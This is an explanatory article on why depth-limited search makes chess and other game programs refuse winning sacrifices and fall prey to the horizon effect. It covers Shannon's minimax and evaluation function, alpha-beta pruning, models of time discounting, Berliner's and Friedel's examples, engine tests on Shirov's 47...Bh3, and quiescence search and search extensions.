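# How limited search makes game-playing programs short-sighted, and whether this amounts to discounting the future

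## What does a game program do when it cannot search to the end of the game?

Programs that play chess and similar games choose their moves by search. A program lists its possible moves, the opponent's possible replies to each, its own answers to those replies, and so on as far as its speed allows. It then estimates how good the resulting positions are and plays the move that leads to the best one it can force. A chess program cannot search to the end of the game unless the end is already near, so it relies on these estimates to account for the play it has not searched.

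A typical weakness of programs with little computing power is to take a pawn and lose the game because of it a few moves later. They also turn down good sacrifices, where a player gives up material now for a larger return later. The blog post *Against long term thinking* describes the same weakness in kalah, a board game in which one player can win a large haul at the very end. Its author wrote a kalah program in high school that could search only four or five moves ahead. The program made small gains along the way, but its human opponent collected the haul and won.

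A chess program's only goal is to win, and a win on move 60 is worth as much as a win on move 20. But a program that cannot search to the end of the game seems impatient, as if it preferred a small gain now to a large one later. In a LessWrong discussion, Tim Tyler took the chess case as a sign that limited resources lead all kinds of agents to discount the future. To judge that claim, we need to know what the programs compute and have a definition of discounting precise enough to compare them with.

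### Minimax on a small tree

Chess programmers count moves in plies. A ply is one move by one player, so a move and its reply make two plies. The game tree of a position contains every sequence of moves that can follow from it, with each legal move forming a branch to a new position. The search depth is the number of plies a program looks ahead, and the positions where it stops are called leaf positions. The program scores each leaf position with an evaluation function, which is a formula or neural network that estimates how good a position is without searching further. A positive score means that the position is better for White, and a negative score means that it is better for Black.

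Suppose White has three possible moves, Black has three replies to each, and the search depth is two plies. That makes nine leaf positions.

| White's move | After reply 1 | After reply 2 | After reply 3 | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +4 | +2 | +1 |
| B | −7 | +3 | +9 | −7 |
| C | −6 | 0 | +5 | −6 |

The highest number in the tree is the +9 after move B, but White can reach it only if Black chooses a worse reply, because Black's first reply to B leads to −7. Minimax accounts for this by assuming that each side plays its best reply and working back from the leaf positions. Black would pick the lowest number in each row, which gives the last column. White picks the highest number in that column and plays A. In a deeper tree, the program alternates between taking the lowest and highest values until it reaches the current position.

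In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the Bell Laboratories mathematician Claude Shannon worked out this procedure in enough detail for a computer to follow. The three values in the last column come from Shannon's diagram, and the nine leaf values are made up to fit them.

### Why the search has to stop

Minimax needs no estimates if the search reaches the end of the game, because every leaf position is then a win, a draw or a loss. Working back from these results gives the true value of every earlier position. Every chess position is therefore a forced win for White, a forced win for Black or a draw. Shannon remarked that two players of unlimited intellect would survey the pieces, and then one of them would resign or offer a draw.

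A program cannot search to the end of a chess game because the tree of possible moves is too large. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a move and its reply give roughly 1,000 possibilities. Shannon assumed that a game lasts 40 moves on each side, which gives 1,000^40, or 10^120, variations. He calculated that a machine examining one variation every microsecond would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move, though the division actually gives about 10^106 years. A dictionary listing the right move for every position would also be impractical, because it would need about 10^43 entries.

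Faster computers have not removed the obstacle. Chess remains unsolved, as Hindustan Times' *Black is OK. White has a problem* (2026) notes, although the vast majority of games between chess engines now end in draws. These draws support what Shannon supposed from the games of human masters, that the starting position is a draw, but they don't prove it, because the engines also stop searching before the end of the game.

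In 1950 even a shallow search was slow. Looking three moves ahead for each side, or six plies, took about a billion evaluations, which at a microsecond each came to more than 16 minutes per move. Shannon expected such a program to play weakly as well as slowly, because it would follow every line, even the pointless ones, to exactly six plies and stop there even with a king in check. Human masters search differently. In an experiment by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, which Shannon cites, a master choosing a move examined 16 variations, from one to nine plies deep, and considered 44 positions in all.

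### Shannon's evaluation function

Since the search stops short, the choice of move depends on the values at the leaf positions. Shannon offered an illustrative formula for calculating them. For each feature in the table, the program subtracts Black's number from White's and multiplies the difference by the feature's weight. It then adds the results to get the value of the position.

| Feature | Weight |
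|---|---|
| King | 200 |
| Queen | 9 |
| Rook | 5 |
| Bishop or knight | 3 |
| Pawn | 1 |
| Weak pawn (doubled, backward or isolated) | −0.5 |
| Mobility (each legal move available) | 0.1 |

If White has one more knight than Black, two fewer pawns, one more isolated pawn and five more legal moves, Shannon's formula gives 3 − 2 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so White is ahead by about one pawn. Shannon noted that a full formula would need many more terms.

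Shannon gave the king a value of 200 so that the evaluation would account for checkmate. Any number larger than all the other terms together would work, because losing the king only has to outweigh everything else. He called the 0.5 and the 0.1 rough estimates, and claimed only statistical validity for chess principles of this sort. A player with an extra rook usually wins, but for almost any such rule somebody can construct a position that breaks it.

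The formula is also misleading halfway through an exchange. If White's queen has just taken Black's and Black is about to take back, the count puts White nine points ahead. Later programs therefore add a quiescence search, a narrow extra search, mostly of captures, that continues until the position is calm enough to evaluate.

Whatever lies beyond the search depth can affect the program's choice only through this number. Shannon therefore wrote in an appendix that the evaluation should reflect long-term advantages, the ones likely to outlast the variations the machine can calculate. Pawn structure belongs in the formula for that reason, since a weak pawn tends to stay weak. But material counts for most of the score, and it can change hands a ply after the search stops. Shannon still expected the program to give up a queen readily if the mate or material it gained in return came within the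 search limits.

### Nim, where one ply is enough

Nim shows what happens when the evaluation is exact. Two players take turns removing one or more matches from any one of several piles. In the usual mathematical version, whoever takes the last match wins.

You can tell who is winning by writing the size of each pile in binary, one number under another, and counting the ones in each column. If every column has an even number of ones, the player about to move will lose against correct play; otherwise that player can force a win. With piles of 3, 4 and 5 matches, or 011, 100 and 101 in binary, the middle column has a single one, so the player to move can force a win. Removing two matches from the pile of 3 leaves 001, 100 and 101. Every column is then even, so the opponent will lose against correct play.

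A machine with this test needs to look only one ply ahead. It tries each legal move, applies the test to the resulting position, and picks a move that leaves the opponent lost. Westinghouse built such a machine and showed it at the New York World's Fair of 1939. No sacrifice or trap, however long, could lead it into a mistake, because the test accounts for the whole remaining game. A short search makes a program short-sighted only when it is joined to an evaluation that misses part of what is coming, as happens in chess.

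### Alpha-beta pruning

A chess program can search deeper on the same computer by skipping branches that cannot change its choice of move. The standard method is alpha-beta pruning. In the small tree above, suppose the program has examined move A and found it worth +1. It then examines B, where the first reply gives −7. Black can now hold B to −7 or lower whatever the other two replies lead to, so White will not play B and the program need not evaluate them. It can also drop C after the first reply, which gives −6. The program has evaluated five leaf positions instead of nine and still plays A, as full minimax would. The saving depends on the order in which it examines the moves. If it had examined B first, then C, then A, it would have evaluated all nine positions. If it always examines the best move first, a search of d plies with b moves in each position needs only about 2 × b^(d/2) evaluations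 instead of b^d. For 30 moves and four plies, that means 1,799 evaluations instead of 810,000. Searching eight plies then takes about 1.6 million, only twice what plain minimax needs for four, so at best the method roughly doubles the depth for the same effort. In a passage quoted in *Alpha Beta*, a page on ChessProgramming.org, the computer scientist John McCarthy, one of several people who discovered the method independently, wrote that it characterises human play, yet the early chess programmers, including Shannon and Alan Turing, had not noticed it.

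### What it means to discount the future

In economics, to discount the future is to give a later benefit less weight than the same benefit now. A discount function D(t) puts a figure on this: it is the weight that an agent gives to a reward t steps away, relative to the same reward now. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the standard form in 1937. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, a long review of the research, write it as

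D(t) = (1 / (1 + ρ))^t

where ρ is the discount rate. This is exponential discounting, and its defining feature is that each further step of delay shrinks the weight by the same proportion. Take a rate of 20 percent a day, which is absurdly steep but keeps the arithmetic short, and a choice between $100 today and $110 tomorrow. Tomorrow's $110 is worth 110 / 1.2, or $91.67, so the agent takes the $100. Now push both payments back by 30 days. The $100 is worth 42 cents and the $110 is worth 39 cents, and the agent still prefers the $100. Under exponential discounting an equal delay to both rewards never changes the choice.

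Hyperbolic discounting follows a different curve:

D(t) = 1 / (1 + αt)

With α at 0.2 per day, tomorrow's $110 is again worth $91.67 and the agent again takes $100 today. But if the $100 is 30 days away, it is worth 100 / 7, or $14.29, while the $110 a day later is worth 110 / 7.2, or $15.28. The agent now plans to wait for the $110, but on the thirtieth day it will take the $100. Dropping an earlier plan when nothing unexpected has happened is called time inconsistency.

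People's answers in experiments tend to fit the hyperbolic curve better. Frederick and colleagues describe a 1981 study in which Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would need in a month, a year or ten years to match $15 now. The median answers were $20, $50 and $100, which imply yearly discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 percent. But when Frederick and colleagues compared estimates across many studies and left out those with horizons of a year or less, the rate no longer fell as the horizon lengthened. Also, in most experiments on choices like $100 against $110, people answer about both dates in one sitting and are not brought back a month later to see whether they change their minds.

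A discount function specifies how much less a later reward counts, but not why. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a future consequence, including uncertainty and changing tastes, and "time preference" only for the preference for having utility sooner rather than later. This narrower notion is also called pure time preference, which means caring less about a benefit only because it comes later. Someone who takes $100 today instead of $110 later because they doubt the $110 will arrive may have no pure time preference.

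Poor foresight can produce the same pattern of choices. The economist Arthur Pigou wrote in 1920 that "our telescopic faculty is defective", so that people see future pleasures on a reduced scale. In *Myopia and Discounting*, Gabaix and Laibson (2022) formalise this idea with a model of agents who are perfectly patient but cannot see the future clearly, and they call the resulting behaviour as-if discounting. In one of their examples, a driver sees a pothole, judges it to be small, and realises its true size too late to brake. The driver fails to brake because of this misjudgement, not because a jolt matters less when it is a few seconds away.

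Gabaix and Laibson argue that as-if discounting would vanish in an agent with full information about the future, while a pure time preference would remain. A chess program would have full information if it could search to the end of the game. Minimax would then play a sacrifice that wins in 80 plies as readily as one that wins in four, because a win has the same value however many plies it takes.

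## Why does a shallow search refuse a winning sacrifice?

A program that searches to a fixed depth can count the loss from a sacrifice but miss the gain that follows, and simple algebra shows when this happens.

### A sacrifice as an investment

Suppose White can give up material worth c pawns now and win back material worth g pawns at ply n, with g greater than c. White also has a quiet move that leaves the material as it is, and the program scores that move at zero. White's offer is ply 1 and Black's capture is ply 2, so the search depth d has to be at least two for the loss to count. A program that only adds up material at the leaf positions scores the sacrifice as

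−c, if d is less than n

g − c, if d is n or more

In the shallower search the sacrifice scores below zero, so the program plays the quiet move. The size of the return makes no difference here. Two sacrifices that each give up a rook both score −5 in a search that stops too early, even if one wins a queen and the other wins the game. The return counts in full if it arrives at ply d and not at all if it arrives at ply d + 1, so it doesn't fade gradually with distance.

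Say White gives up a rook, worth 5 on Shannon's scale, and wins the black queen, worth 9, at ply 7. A five-ply search ends with White a rook down and scores the line −5. A seven-ply search scores it +4, so the program plays the sacrifice. A six-ply search would be enough if followed by a quiescence search, which would examine the queen capture at ply 7.

The same sums with the signs reversed explain why a weak program takes a pawn it should leave alone. Here the opponent offers material worth c, and taking it loses material worth g at ply n. If d is less than n, the program scores the capture at +c and plays it. If the search reaches ply n, the score is c − g, which is negative, and the program declines. *Computer Chess History 1978*, a Chess.com post about early commercial programs, describes a program of this kind that could be led into taking one pawn after another, each further from the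 centre, while a decisive attack was imminent.

A greedy capture is easier to notice than a refused sacrifice, although both have the same cause. A program that takes a poisoned pawn soon loses something on the board, but when it refuses a winning sacrifice, the game continues and people may never find out that it missed a win.

### How much the evaluation has to notice

So far the program has only counted material. A better evaluation function might detect at the leaf position that Black's king is exposed or that the queen is running out of squares, and give White some credit for it. Let k be the fraction of the return g that the evaluation credits before the return arrives. When d is less than n, the sacrifice now scores kg − c instead of −c. The program plays it if that is above zero, which means

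k > c/g

When sacrificing a rook wins a queen, c/g is 5/9, or about 0.56, so the evaluation has to credit a little over half of the queen's value in advance.

| Fraction credited in advance (k) | Score from five plies | Score from seven plies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | +4 |
| 0.4 | −1.4 | +4 |
| 0.6 | +0.4 | +4 |
| 1 | +4 | +4 |

The program wrongly refuses the sacrifice only when it searches five plies and k is 0 or 0.4. The error therefore requires both a short search and an evaluation that leaves out most of what follows. The Nim machine of 1939 looked only one ply ahead but never made this mistake, because its test accounted for the whole rest of the game. A program with k = 0 also avoids it if its search reaches the return on the sacrifice. UC Irvine's lecture notes *ICS 180, Winter 1999* (1999) recommend the same two remedies, more knowledge in the evaluation or a deeper search, for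 programs that throw away pawns to delay the loss of a trapped bishop.

The estimate doesn't have to be accurate. At k = 0.6, the five-ply search undervalues the sacrifice by more than three pawns and still picks the right move. Smaller sacrifices are also easier to get right. If White gives up only a pawn to win the queen, k only has to exceed 1/9. But an evaluation that gives generous credit for every attack will overvalue attacks that fail, and the program will then make unsound sacrifices.

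Under Shannon's formula, which gives 0.1 points per legal move, k can be low. To make up for a lost rook through mobility alone, White would need 50 more legal moves than Black, but a typical position has only about 30. Even a large lead of ten moves adds only one point, which makes k about 0.11 in the rook example, far short of 0.56.

### A mate at ply 19

*Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974), a doctoral thesis from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a much longer combination, in which White can force mate by giving up the queen on the first move. A former world champion played it in a simultaneous display of 20 games.

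White begins by giving check with the queen on a square where a black knight can take it. After the knight takes, White gives seven checks in a row, starting with a pawn capture, and chases the black king up the board. The last of these checks wins the knight. White then advances a pawn one square, which threatens mate, and no reply helps Black. White mates with a rook on the tenth move, at ply 19.

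A material count barely reflects this. White is nine points down after losing the queen and eight down after capturing a pawn. Capturing the knight at ply 15 cuts the deficit to five, where it stays until the mate. A program that searched 17 plies and only counted material would still reject the winning move. With the king at Shannon's value of 200, the threshold c/g is only 9/200, or 4.5 percent, but to pass it the evaluation would have to credit White's attack with more than nine pawns after the queen is lost.

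According to Berliner, the best programs of the day searched about five plies, and a program that considered ten or more moves in every position could hardly go further. Considering all of the roughly 30 legal moves takes even more computation. The figures below assume, as Shannon did, one evaluation per microsecond.

| Search with 30 moves in each position | Leaf positions | Time |
|---|---|---|
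| 5 plies, plain minimax | 2.4 × 10^7 | 24 seconds |
| 19 plies, plain minimax | 1.2 × 10^28 | 370 trillion years |
| 19 plies, ideal alpha-beta pruning | about 6 × 10^14 | 19 years |

Ideal pruning reduces the number of final positions the program must evaluate to exactly 30^10 + 30^9 − 1, which is on the order of 10^14. This is an enormous reduction, but it still leaves far too many positions for a program to find the move in a few minutes.

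Berliner believed that 99 percent of human masters would solve the position. Black has few replies to each check, so the main line hardly branches, and he thought the hard part was suspecting that such a king hunt might exist. A search that considered only two moves in each position would have about 520,000 lines to examine at 19 plies. His program, CAPS-II, considered between 1.5 and 3 moves per position by looking only for forcing play, though it did not play a good complete game.

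Combinations of this length may be rare, and Berliner granted that a master need not play them, but he insisted that a master must be able to defend against them. He argued that a program that cannot look ten plies ahead is open to any threat ten plies deep, and can never find a five-move threat of its own that depends on the opponent's resistance. From experience, he thought that a player has to look 14 or more plies ahead at least once a game. That estimate is a strong player's judgement, not a measurement, but his argument covers both of the model's errors, walking into the trap and missing the sacrifice. He blamed the evaluation as well as the depth, because whatever the evaluation cannot detect at the leaf position "does not exist as far as the program is concerned".

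### Shirov's bishop move

Programs still refused winning sacrifices after computers became faster. The best-known later case is from Veselin Topalov's game against Alexei Shirov in Linares, Spain, on 4 March 1998. Shirov, playing Black, had a bishop and four pawns against a bishop and two pawns. But the bishops were on opposite colours, and in such endings the weaker side can often draw by blocking the pawns on squares the other bishop cannot attack.

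The grandmaster Speelman explains in *Chess*, a newspaper column from the same year, that Shirov needed to bring his king into play before Topalov could set up that blockade. Shirov's own bishop was in the king's way. *Brilliant Endgames, Shirov Style*, an article on Chess.com, adds that an ordinary bishop move such as 47...Bg4 would have been too slow, because the white king would have reached e3 in time. Shirov played 47...Bh3, attacking a pawn that could take the bishop. Topalov took it, the black king moved from e6 to b3 over the next few moves, and Topalov resigned.

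The final position came 13 plies after the sacrifice. White was then two pawns ahead in material, and Black had won back nothing. Topalov resigned because he could not stop Black's two far-apart passed pawns, but Black was still some moves away from regaining the material.

Humans also found the move hard to believe. In Patishi's *How fast can your engine see the solution to this position?* (2021), a thread on the computer-chess forum TalkChess, the user Ajedrecista recounts a report from the Spanish newspaper *El País*. The grandmasters analysing the game had agreed that it should be a draw, and the program Fritz 5 confirmed this. When Shirov moved his bishop, the move first looked like a blunder. The *British Chess Magazine* later asked ten experts, including Speelman, to choose the most amazing move of all time from a list of 50, and they chose this one.

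Forum users have run many engines on the position. The 2016 results in the table come from another TalkChess thread, *Shirov's Bh3, Houdini solves it*, and the 2021 results from the thread that Patishi started.

| Engine | Date of test | Computer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, development version | December 2016 | Laptop, four threads | Chose 47...Bh3 after 4 min 39 s, at depth 52 |
| Stockfish, another development version | December 2016 | Not given | Still chose 47...a3 after 3 min 5 s, at depth 67 |
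| Stockfish MateFinder | December 2016 | Not given | Chose 47...Bh3 after 3 s, at depth 31 |
| RubiChess | February 2021 | One thread | Chose 47...Bh3 after 16 min 31 s, at depth 61 |
| Stockfish 12 | February 2021 | Same computer, one thread | Chose 47...Bh3 after 1 min 39 s, at depth 57 |
| Stockfish 12 | February 2021 | Ten-core desktop | Almost 20 s |
| Stockfish 13 | February 2021 | Same desktop | A few seconds |

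By early 2021, one of the strongest engines needed only seconds to solve the position on a good desktop computer. The timings are rough because most come from single runs on users' own machines, and the user with the laptop suspected a lucky run. Patishi first reported that the engine Dragon solved the position in half a second, but then found that it did so only when he asked for its two best moves, and took much longer when he asked for one.

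An engine at depth 50 still chose a different move, even though the game was over 13 plies after the sacrifice, because modern engines do not search every line to the depth they report. In the laptop run, Stockfish had examined 437 million positions when it reached depth 52 and switched to 47...Bh3. A full search to that depth would need more than 10^30 positions, even with only 15 legal moves in each position and ideal alpha-beta pruning. The engine reaches that depth by cutting short the lines that look bad early on, such as one that begins by losing a bishop. In the investment model, d therefore has to be the depth to which the engine searches the sacrifice itself, which may be far below the reported depth.

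MateFinder, the version of Stockfish that needed three seconds, prunes much less than the ordinary one, so its result fits this explanation. A test from *Hard-Talkchess-2020 set, final release* (2020), a thread about positions that engines find difficult, fits it too. The engine Minic struggled to find a mate in five that begins with a quiet bishop move, but its mate-finding mode solved the position in 70 milliseconds, at depth 8. The set's compiler also included a queen sacrifice that mates in eight moves, or 15 plies, because engines that search unpromising moves to a reduced depth could still miss it.

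An unpruned search follows even the strangest moves within its depth, as the lecture notes in UC Irvine's *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997) point out. But that depth is small, and one user in *Shirov's Bh3, Houdini solves it* had little doubt that aggressive pruning makes engines stronger overall, even though it misses such moves. The user complained that engines had gained hundreds of rating points over several years but made no progress on this position.

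Besides the pruning problem, the laptop engine overrated its earlier choice, 47...a3. Another user played out the engine's own main line and showed that the move leads to a dead draw, but Stockfish scored that line at +2.26 for Black, roughly the value of Black's two extra pawns. The condition k > c/g assumes that the program correctly scores the quiet alternative as zero. If the program gives it a score of a, the sacrifice has to satisfy kg − c > a. Shirov's move leaves Black two pawns down on a plain count, so the search had to find more than four pawns of compensation to prefer the move. If the engine had correctly scored the draw as zero, a little over two would have been enough.

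Writing an evaluation that scores such endings correctly is difficult. Lyudmil Tsvetkov, who took part in the 2016 discussion, pointed out that whether two widely separated passed pawns win or only draw can depend on which files they stand on and where the remaining pawns are. He guessed that a precise rule for this one type of ending would take 500 lines of code. Another participant, Uri Blass, thought the evaluation did not need to be so exact. He argued that if Black wins 30 percent of such positions and draws the rest, a score of about +0.6 would be reasonable, and that the real fault was scoring a drawing move as an almost certain win. In his own test, without the stored endgame results that many users add, Stockfish scored 47...a3 at +6.54 after more than an hour. Engines have since replaced most of their hand-written rules with neural networks, but they still reject some sound sacrifices.

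## What is the horizon effect?

Programmers use the name horizon effect for errors that arise because a program's choice ignores events just beyond its search depth. A program may refuse a winning sacrifice because its search stops before reaching the return. A stranger error occurs when the program's own moves determine whether the search reaches an event. Suppose a program is bound to lose a bishop, but can delay the loss by two plies with a move that forces a reply. If the delay puts the loss past the search depth, the score no longer includes it. The program then plays the delaying move, even if that gives up a pawn, and still loses the bishop.

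Programmers had seen such errors since at least 1952 without agreeing on a name. On a 1971 panel, one of them called the problem the ostrich effect, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Horizon Effect*. Berliner (1973) introduced the present name in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* and traced the errors to how the evaluation function interacts with the rules for ending the search. His 1974 thesis works through examples of two kinds, which he called the negative and the positive horizon effect.

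### Giving up a pawn and a rook to "save" a bishop

In the negative effect, the program accepts an extra loss to delay one it cannot prevent. In Berliner's example, a black pawn attacks White's bishop on a4. The bishop can retreat to b3, but Black then wins it by advancing another pawn to c4. The program searches three plies, then runs a quiescence search that looks only at captures. Three of the lines it examines matter here.

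| Line | What the quiescence search finds | Result for White |
|---|---|---|
| 1.Bb3 c4 2.any move | Black captures the bishop | Loses a bishop, at best for a pawn |
| 1.e5 bxa4 2.exf6 | White has taken a knight in return | Material level |
| 1.e5 dxe5 2.Bb3 | No capture wins the bishop | Loses a pawn |

The move 1.e5 attacks a black knight, so Black does better to take the pawn than the bishop. White then retreats the bishop to b3, which uses up the three plies. Black can still win the bishop by advancing to c4, but the quiescence search leaves out that move because it is not a capture. The program therefore scores 1.e5 as the loss of one pawn and plays it.

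After Black takes the pawn, the next search reaches the advance to c4 again, so the program looks for another way to delay it. It finds 2.Rxd7, which gives up a rook for a bishop. Black recaptures, White retreats its bishop to b3 at the third ply, and the search again ends just before the pawn advance. On Shannon's scale, White has lost three points through the pawn and the rook-for-bishop trade, as much as its remaining bishop is worth, and Black can still win that bishop.

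The total can grow like this because each search starts from the current position. The lost pawn no longer affects the choice, so the program compares only the next delay with the loss of the bishop. The search limit is also a moving horizon, since it advances with the game and always lies the same number of plies ahead. Berliner had watched programs give up material in this way for five or six moves in a row, until a position in which they were well ahead became hopeless. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990), in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, an article about their program Deep Thought, call this behaviour a form of chess suicide that even the weakest human players do not commit.

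### Cashing in a pawn too early

The positive effect concerns gains. In one of Berliner's positions, White has a pawn two squares from promotion, and Black's knight guards the square in front of it. A three-ply search finds that White can advance the pawn at once. Black must capture it with the knight to stop it from becoming a queen, and White recaptures. White comes out two points ahead, a knight for a pawn, but then has to give mate with only a bishop and a knight, which is difficult.

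White could do much better by first moving the bishop twice, to e5 and then d4. Black cannot prevent this, and afterwards the pawn promotes before Black can give up the knight for it. Exchanging a pawn for a queen gains eight points instead of two. But the new queen appears at ply 7 at the earliest, so a three-ply search does not reach it and the program takes the two points.

Berliner thought that even a five-ply search could be excused for missing the better plan. Besides the search depth, he blamed the program's lack of knowledge that a gain it had found might be available later in a better form. He suggested treating such a pawn like money in the bank, which the program would not spend until it had looked at the ways to spend it.

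A similar mistake happens with positional advantages. Suppose the evaluation adds points for a rook on an open file (a column with no pawns), and White can open a file at any time with a pawn capture. White should first put a rook behind the pawn. But if White captures first and then moves the rook, a three-ply search ends with White alone controlling the file, one ply before Black's rook contests it. If White moves the rook first, the search includes Black's reply and the score is lower, so the program opens the file too soon.

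Sometimes the gain does not exist. In another of Berliner's positions, a white knight would stand well on e5, but a black pawn can drive it away immediately. A five-ply program finds that it can trade pawns and rooks first and put the knight on e5 at the fifth ply. The search ends there, with the knight still on its strong square. Black will chase it off on the next move, and White gains nothing from the trades.

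### Friedel's tests of 1983

Ten years later, the chess computers sold in shops had more refined search methods but made the same errors. In *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, a translation of his 1983 magazine article, Friedel (2020) describes an ending that Black wins easily by giving up a rook. Many programs of the time tried to save the rook by putting four pawns, one after another, in the path of White's bishop. The bishop took them all, which left a draw. Current engines find a forced mate for Black in 14 or 15 moves after a second or two of search.

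Friedel also played against the CC Sensory 9 on one of its lower levels. In the starting position White can take a black knight in the corner, but then the machine has no knight left to save and wins with its king and pawns. Friedel moved his king away from the knight instead. The machine first considered the winning advance of its own king, but its search showed that White's king could then return and attack the knight. Offering a pawn to White's bishop delayed the loss of the knight beyond the depth of its search, so the machine did that, and two moves later it offered another. With both pawns gone, the game was a draw.

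In another ending, from Friedel's *Darkness on the Horizon (2)* (2020), a white pawn is on its way to promotion. Black can ignore it and win by bringing the king forward. Several 1983 programs instead gave up six pawns to delay the promotion. They gave up the last one by promoting it with check on a square where the bishop could take the new queen. White could then force mate in 11 moves. Friedel built these positions to provoke the error and did not count how many machines made it, so the positions don't show how often it spoiled ordinary games.

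The horizon effect once produced a good move. Friedel gave one of the best table-top machines a 1922 study by Leonid Kubbel, in which White appears unable to stop a black pawn from promoting. The solution begins with a knight sacrifice and ends in mate at ply 11. After about an hour and a half the machine chose the sacrifice, which impressed Friedel. But a reader, Timm Deeg, tried the white king and knight on different squares and showed that the machine had not found the mate. The sacrifice only delayed Black's promotion beyond the depth of its search. When Friedel left the machine running overnight, it switched to a losing king move.

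### What a quiescence search leaves out

Quiescence search deals well with exchanges that the main search breaks off halfway, but threats that begin with a quiet move are harder. Berliner attributes the problem to the quiescence search considering fewer kinds of moves than the main search. The main search considers every move, so it finds the pawn advance that wins the bishop. If a delaying move pushes that advance into the quiescence search, the program misses it because it considers only captures there. Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, adds that the quiescence searches of the time also coped badly with threats of mate and with forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once.

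Marsland illustrates the effect with a position based on work by Hermann Kaindl. A white bishop attacks Black's queen along a diagonal, and Black can block the diagonal with one pawn after another. The bishop takes each pawn and attacks the queen again. An eight-ply search ends after four pawn moves and four captures, with the queen still on the board and Black to move. The program may then score the line as losing four pawns but keeping the queen.

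In *Horizon Effects in modern chess programs?*, an online discussion started by McCracken (1995), Brian Sheppard, who developed the Scrabble program Maven, argued against solving this problem by letting the quiescence search consider more kinds of move. If the search includes a quiet attacking move, it also has to include the quiet moves that might defend against it, or it will overrate the attack. Including them all turns the quiescence search into another full search, which can grow out of control. Sheppard preferred to limit it to captures, checks and promotions, and to use the time saved for a deeper main search.

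A quiescence search that includes too few moves leaves weaker forms of the horizon effect in place, according to *Giraffe* (2015), a paper on a chess engine that learned its own evaluation. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) says that choosing which moves to include is still largely trial and error, because the right settings depend on the program's evaluation function. Programs that use neural networks for evaluation still need the extra search. *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* (2024), a paper on training data for such networks, presents it as the way to reduce the horizon effect.

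### Searching some lines further

Programmers have also extended the main search itself. Whenever Richard Greenblatt's 1967 program found a new main line, the sequence of best moves for both sides, it searched two plies further along that line to check that the advantage lasted. In the bishop example, two more plies after 1.e5 dxe5 2.Bb3 reach Black's pawn advance, so the program would not give up the pawn.

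Berliner pointed out that searching two extra plies can only show whether a one-move threat has gone away. If Black needs two quiet moves to win the bishop, the extended line still stops too early. He thought programmers rarely noticed this because the programs of the day played at a level where two-move threats were rare and other weaknesses lost more games.

Checks need a different remedy because they are especially useful for delaying a loss, since the opponent has to answer them. In the forum post *Re: What is horizon effect?*, Hyatt (2006), one of the programmers of the former computer champion Cray Blitz, describes a player whose queen is trapped. The player can give check after check, using up the whole search depth before the opponent has time to take the queen. Many programs therefore search one ply deeper whenever a move gives check, so that checks don't use up the depth.

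In *Variable Depth Search*, Marsland and Björnsson measured the benefit of such extensions in Abyss'99, a Chinese chess program. They ran it on 50 test positions and tried one extension for checks and another for positions with only one legal reply.

| Search depth | Solved without extensions | Solved with check extension | Solved with both extensions | Time with both, relative to none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
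| 5 plies | 38% | 52% | 60% | 1.58 |
| 6 plies | 50% | 62% | 68% | 1.60 |
| 7 plies | 56% | 74% | 80% | 1.93 |
| 8 plies | 64% | 80% | 86% | 2.03 |

With both extensions, a five-ply search solved nearly as many positions as a plain eight-ply search. That is a large gain for at most twice the time, but solving set problems is not the same as winning games, and the positions did not test the horizon effect separately.

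Singular extensions apply the same idea to moves that are forced in practice although other moves are legal. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who later helped build Deep Thought, thought of them after a game at the 1986 North American computer championship. The two programs had followed a long line in which each side had only one good move at every turn. Neither had calculated who would come out ahead, so the winner was lucky. With Hsu's method, a program searches a move more deeply if it is much better than every alternative.

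This method suits positions with a trapped bishop. Hsu and colleagues explain that the defender may begin with several ways to delay the loss, but as these run out, only one good reply remains, and after it the bishop is captured. The extension follows that reply and reaches the loss. But if several delays are about equally good, no move stands out and the method does not extend the search. This could happen in Kaindl's position, where Black can choose which pawn to block with, at least until few pawns remain.

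To establish that a move stands out, the program also has to search the alternatives, if only to a reduced depth, and that takes time. Marsland and Björnsson found little evidence that singular extensions helped in games between computers. A later form of the technique took less computation and did better. Stockfish 1.6, released in 2009, used it to test only moves that an earlier search had stored as promising. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Singular Extensions* quotes the chess programmer Larry Kaufman, who said this was apparently the main reason for Stockfish 1.6's large jump in strength.

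### Does moving the horizon remove it?

Berliner's general objection to Greenblatt's remedy was that it merely shifted the horizon. *Giraffe* makes the same point about raising the search depth, because every search has to stop somewhere. But in 1995 McCracken, who had been reading the 1970s literature, noticed that he could hardly construct a sensible position that would fool a search of eight to ten plies or more. At that depth, the material sacrificed to push a loss past the horizon usually exceeded the loss itself.

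A little algebra shows when he is right. Suppose the program will lose L pawns' worth of material at ply m. Each delaying move costs p pawns and puts off the loss by two plies. After j delays, the loss comes at ply m + 2j and the program has paid jp. A search of d plies favours delay if some number j satisfies both

m + 2j > d

jp < L

If a bishop is worth three pawns and each delay gives up one pawn, j can be at most two, so a search that reaches four plies beyond m will accept the loss of the bishop. For a queen worth nine pawns, j can be as high as eight, and the search has to reach 16 plies beyond m. This helps to explain why Kaindl's queen example could still mislead an eight-ply search.

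If the program loses nothing by delaying, p is zero and the second condition always holds. Searching deeper then helps only when the program runs out of delays. McCracken suspected that the remaining errors were of this kind. A player might chase a valuable enemy piece around the board for several moves, lose no material by it, and so push a slow attack beyond the search depth. He admitted he had trouble finding real examples. Sheppard replied that such errors did occur, especially against people strong enough to steer the game towards them. He added that minimax tends to find them because it picks the highest score, whether that score is accurate or comes from an evaluation error.

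Berliner wanted to remove the cause by using the same rules in the main search and the quiescence search. He did this in CAPS-II, but the program failed on some problems that a shallow search of every move would have solved. He also suggested keeping a description of each threat the search found and checking at the leaf positions whether the threat still existed.

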